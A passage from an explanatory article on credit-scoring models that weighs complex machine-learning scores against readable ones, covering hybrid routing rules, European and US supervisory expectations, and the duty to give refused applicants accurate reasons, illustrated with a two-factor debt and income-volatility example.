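| Cases sent to the complex model | Share of applicants | Wrong decisions among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 25% |
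| Debt within 0.25 of the cut-off | 25% | 19% |
| Volatility below −0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 0% |

Sending borderline cases to the complex model works no better here than sending a random quarter of applicants. A rule based on volatility sends the same share and removes every error. The analyst can find such a rule from the disagreements in the parallel run and the later outcomes.

A rule this simple may also make the complex model unnecessary. Once the analyst knows that the effect of debt reverses below −0.5, the lender can add the reversal to the readable model. A hybrid makes more sense when the complex model is clearly more accurate for some group but behaves too irregularly there to summarise. The people in that group then get the least reliable explanations, so the lender should check who they are. If they are mostly young people with short credit histories, for example, a high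 overall share of readable decisions would hide how few of theirs are readable.

A bank can also divide the work by task or by type of loan. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that would let insurers use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. For calculating how much capital a bank must hold, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter minimum on the capital requirement these models can produce.

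### What bank supervisors ask for

European supervisors expect a bank to justify using a complex model. In their 2021 consultation, BaFin and the Bundesbank wrote that modellers must show why the benefits are worth the loss of comprehensibility. They suggested testing machine-learning models against traditional procedures, which could make the results more plausible and easier to explain. They considered explanation methods promising but warned that these methods are themselves models "with assumptions and weaknesses". A bank therefore has to decide in advance which method to use, for whom, and how many individual cases to explain. Frequent retraining adds to the work because it can change the model so much that explanations of the tested version no longer apply.

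The industry replies that BaFin summarised ranged from saying that explanation methods solve the problem to saying that they offer no real solution. Most respondents thought that only the final output needs an explanation, not every intermediate step. Several thought the methods took so much work that only a large gain in performance could justify them. One respondent would accept an opaque model as long as its output was stable and verifiable over time. Another said that risk models should never be pure black boxes.

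The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has since set out more detailed expectations for the internal models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. Banks need the ECB's approval to use these models, which determined about 60% of the large banks' risk-weighted credit exposures in June 2024 (ECB, 2025). The guide published in July 2025 was the first version with a section on machine learning. A June 2026 update removed material on estimating how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw before defaulting, but kept the machine-learning section (Management Solutions, *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, 2026).

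In its current guide, the ECB (2026) expects banks to justify a model's complexity and weigh it against the gain in performance. The more inputs a model has, the more justification it needs. Validation staff, who must be independent of the model's developers, should challenge that justification. Linear and logistic regressions don't count as machine learning under the guide, so a bank that stays with them avoids these additional expectations.

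EU law also requires a capital model's estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". If the link between a model's inputs and outputs is not straightforward, the ECB expects the bank to use a set of explanation tools. These should measure each factor's contribution across all predictions, show how the output varies with that factor, and give the main factors' contributions to each individual prediction. The results must be accurate and robust enough for a person to act on, for example by overriding the model. Banks must document the tools' weaknesses, particularly those of tools that are themselves models, and check at least once a year that the tools are still suitable.

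The two-factor score would have trouble meeting the plausibility requirement because it treats some people as safer when they owe more. A good explanation tool would reveal this reversal, but to show that it is plausible, the bank would also need evidence from repayment records and a convincing account of why the pattern exists.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that developers show how much a complex model improves on simpler challengers in scenarios with very different inputs. Supervisors could also waive part of the explanation requirement if a model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" and its explanations fall only slightly short. In return, the bank would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, strengthen human oversight and be ready to stop using it quickly. Automatic circuit breakers could halt it in extreme conditions. The proposal leaves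 supervisors to decide how large an improvement is significant.

US guidance is looser. The 2011 guidance, as quoted by U.S. Bank, suggested benchmarking models during development and later monitoring. Its April 2026 replacement mentions benchmarking only as one option among several. The Federal Reserve says the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and banks will not face criticism merely for departing from it, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The Fed expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

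The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It announces a plan to ask the public for information on how banks use AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the new guidance leaves out. For now, a US bank can largely decide for itself whether a benchmark is worth running.

### When an applicant is owed reasons

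US lenders have much less freedom when they refuse someone credit, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to tell the applicant the principal reasons. If a credit score contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires them to disclose the key factors that lowered the score. These laws are separate from the guidance on model risk, and FinRegLab's April 2026 framework treats both disclosure duties as current.

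The reasons must be specific and accurately describe the factors the lender used. A lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low, or leave out a principal reason because it is hard to explain. It does not have to say how or why each factor mattered. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination, help people find errors in their credit records and show them what affects their access to credit.

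FinRegLab reports that some lenders once produced these reasons by fitting a linear surrogate to the complex model and explaining the surrogate. It now says lenders should not do this, because the surrogate cannot accurately measure each factor's importance in the complex model. Many lenders have moved to Shapley values. KernelSHAP also fits a regression, but with enough samples its results converge to values defined by the complex model's own outputs. But FinRegLab found large differences between tools in its 2023 tests, so a lender has to test the one it chooses.

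In the two-factor example, suppose an applicant has low debt (d = −0.5) and a very stable income (v = −0.8), and the lender refuses everyone with a score above 0. The complex model gives a score of 0.3, so the lender refuses the applicant. The linear surrogate gives −0.5, which would mean approval, so it cannot explain the refusal. The Shapley values are −0.1 for debt and +0.4 for volatility, so volatility is the principal reason.

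A notice that said only "income volatility" would probably lead this applicant to think the lender considered the income too unstable, when the score is high because the income is so stable. Some lenders avoid this confusion by stating the direction, writing, for example, "too few credit lines" instead of "number of credit lines". FinRegLab considers this especially useful when a model's risk estimate can both rise and fall as a factor increases.

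The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In February 2025, in a case about a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how such a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, and a lender can learn this by querying the model directly.

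Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of significant adverse decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main obligations for high-risk systems, possibly until December 2027, so lenders need to check which dates now apply.

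An explanation based on direct queries would be accurate but strange for the refused applicant. The lender would be telling a careful borrower with a steady job to borrow more or find a less reliable income. Raising debt from −0.5 to 0.1 would change the score from 0.3 to −0.06 and the refusal to an approval. Raising volatility from −0.8 to −0.4 while keeping debt the same would also lead to an approval.

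If repayment records do not support the reversal, the lender should remove it. If they do, the lender has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies refusing people for owing too little. The restricted model, in which more debt never lowers the score, would give this applicant a score of 0 and approve the loan. The lender would lose some money on such loans if the original score was right, but it would no longer have to give anyone that reason for a refusal.
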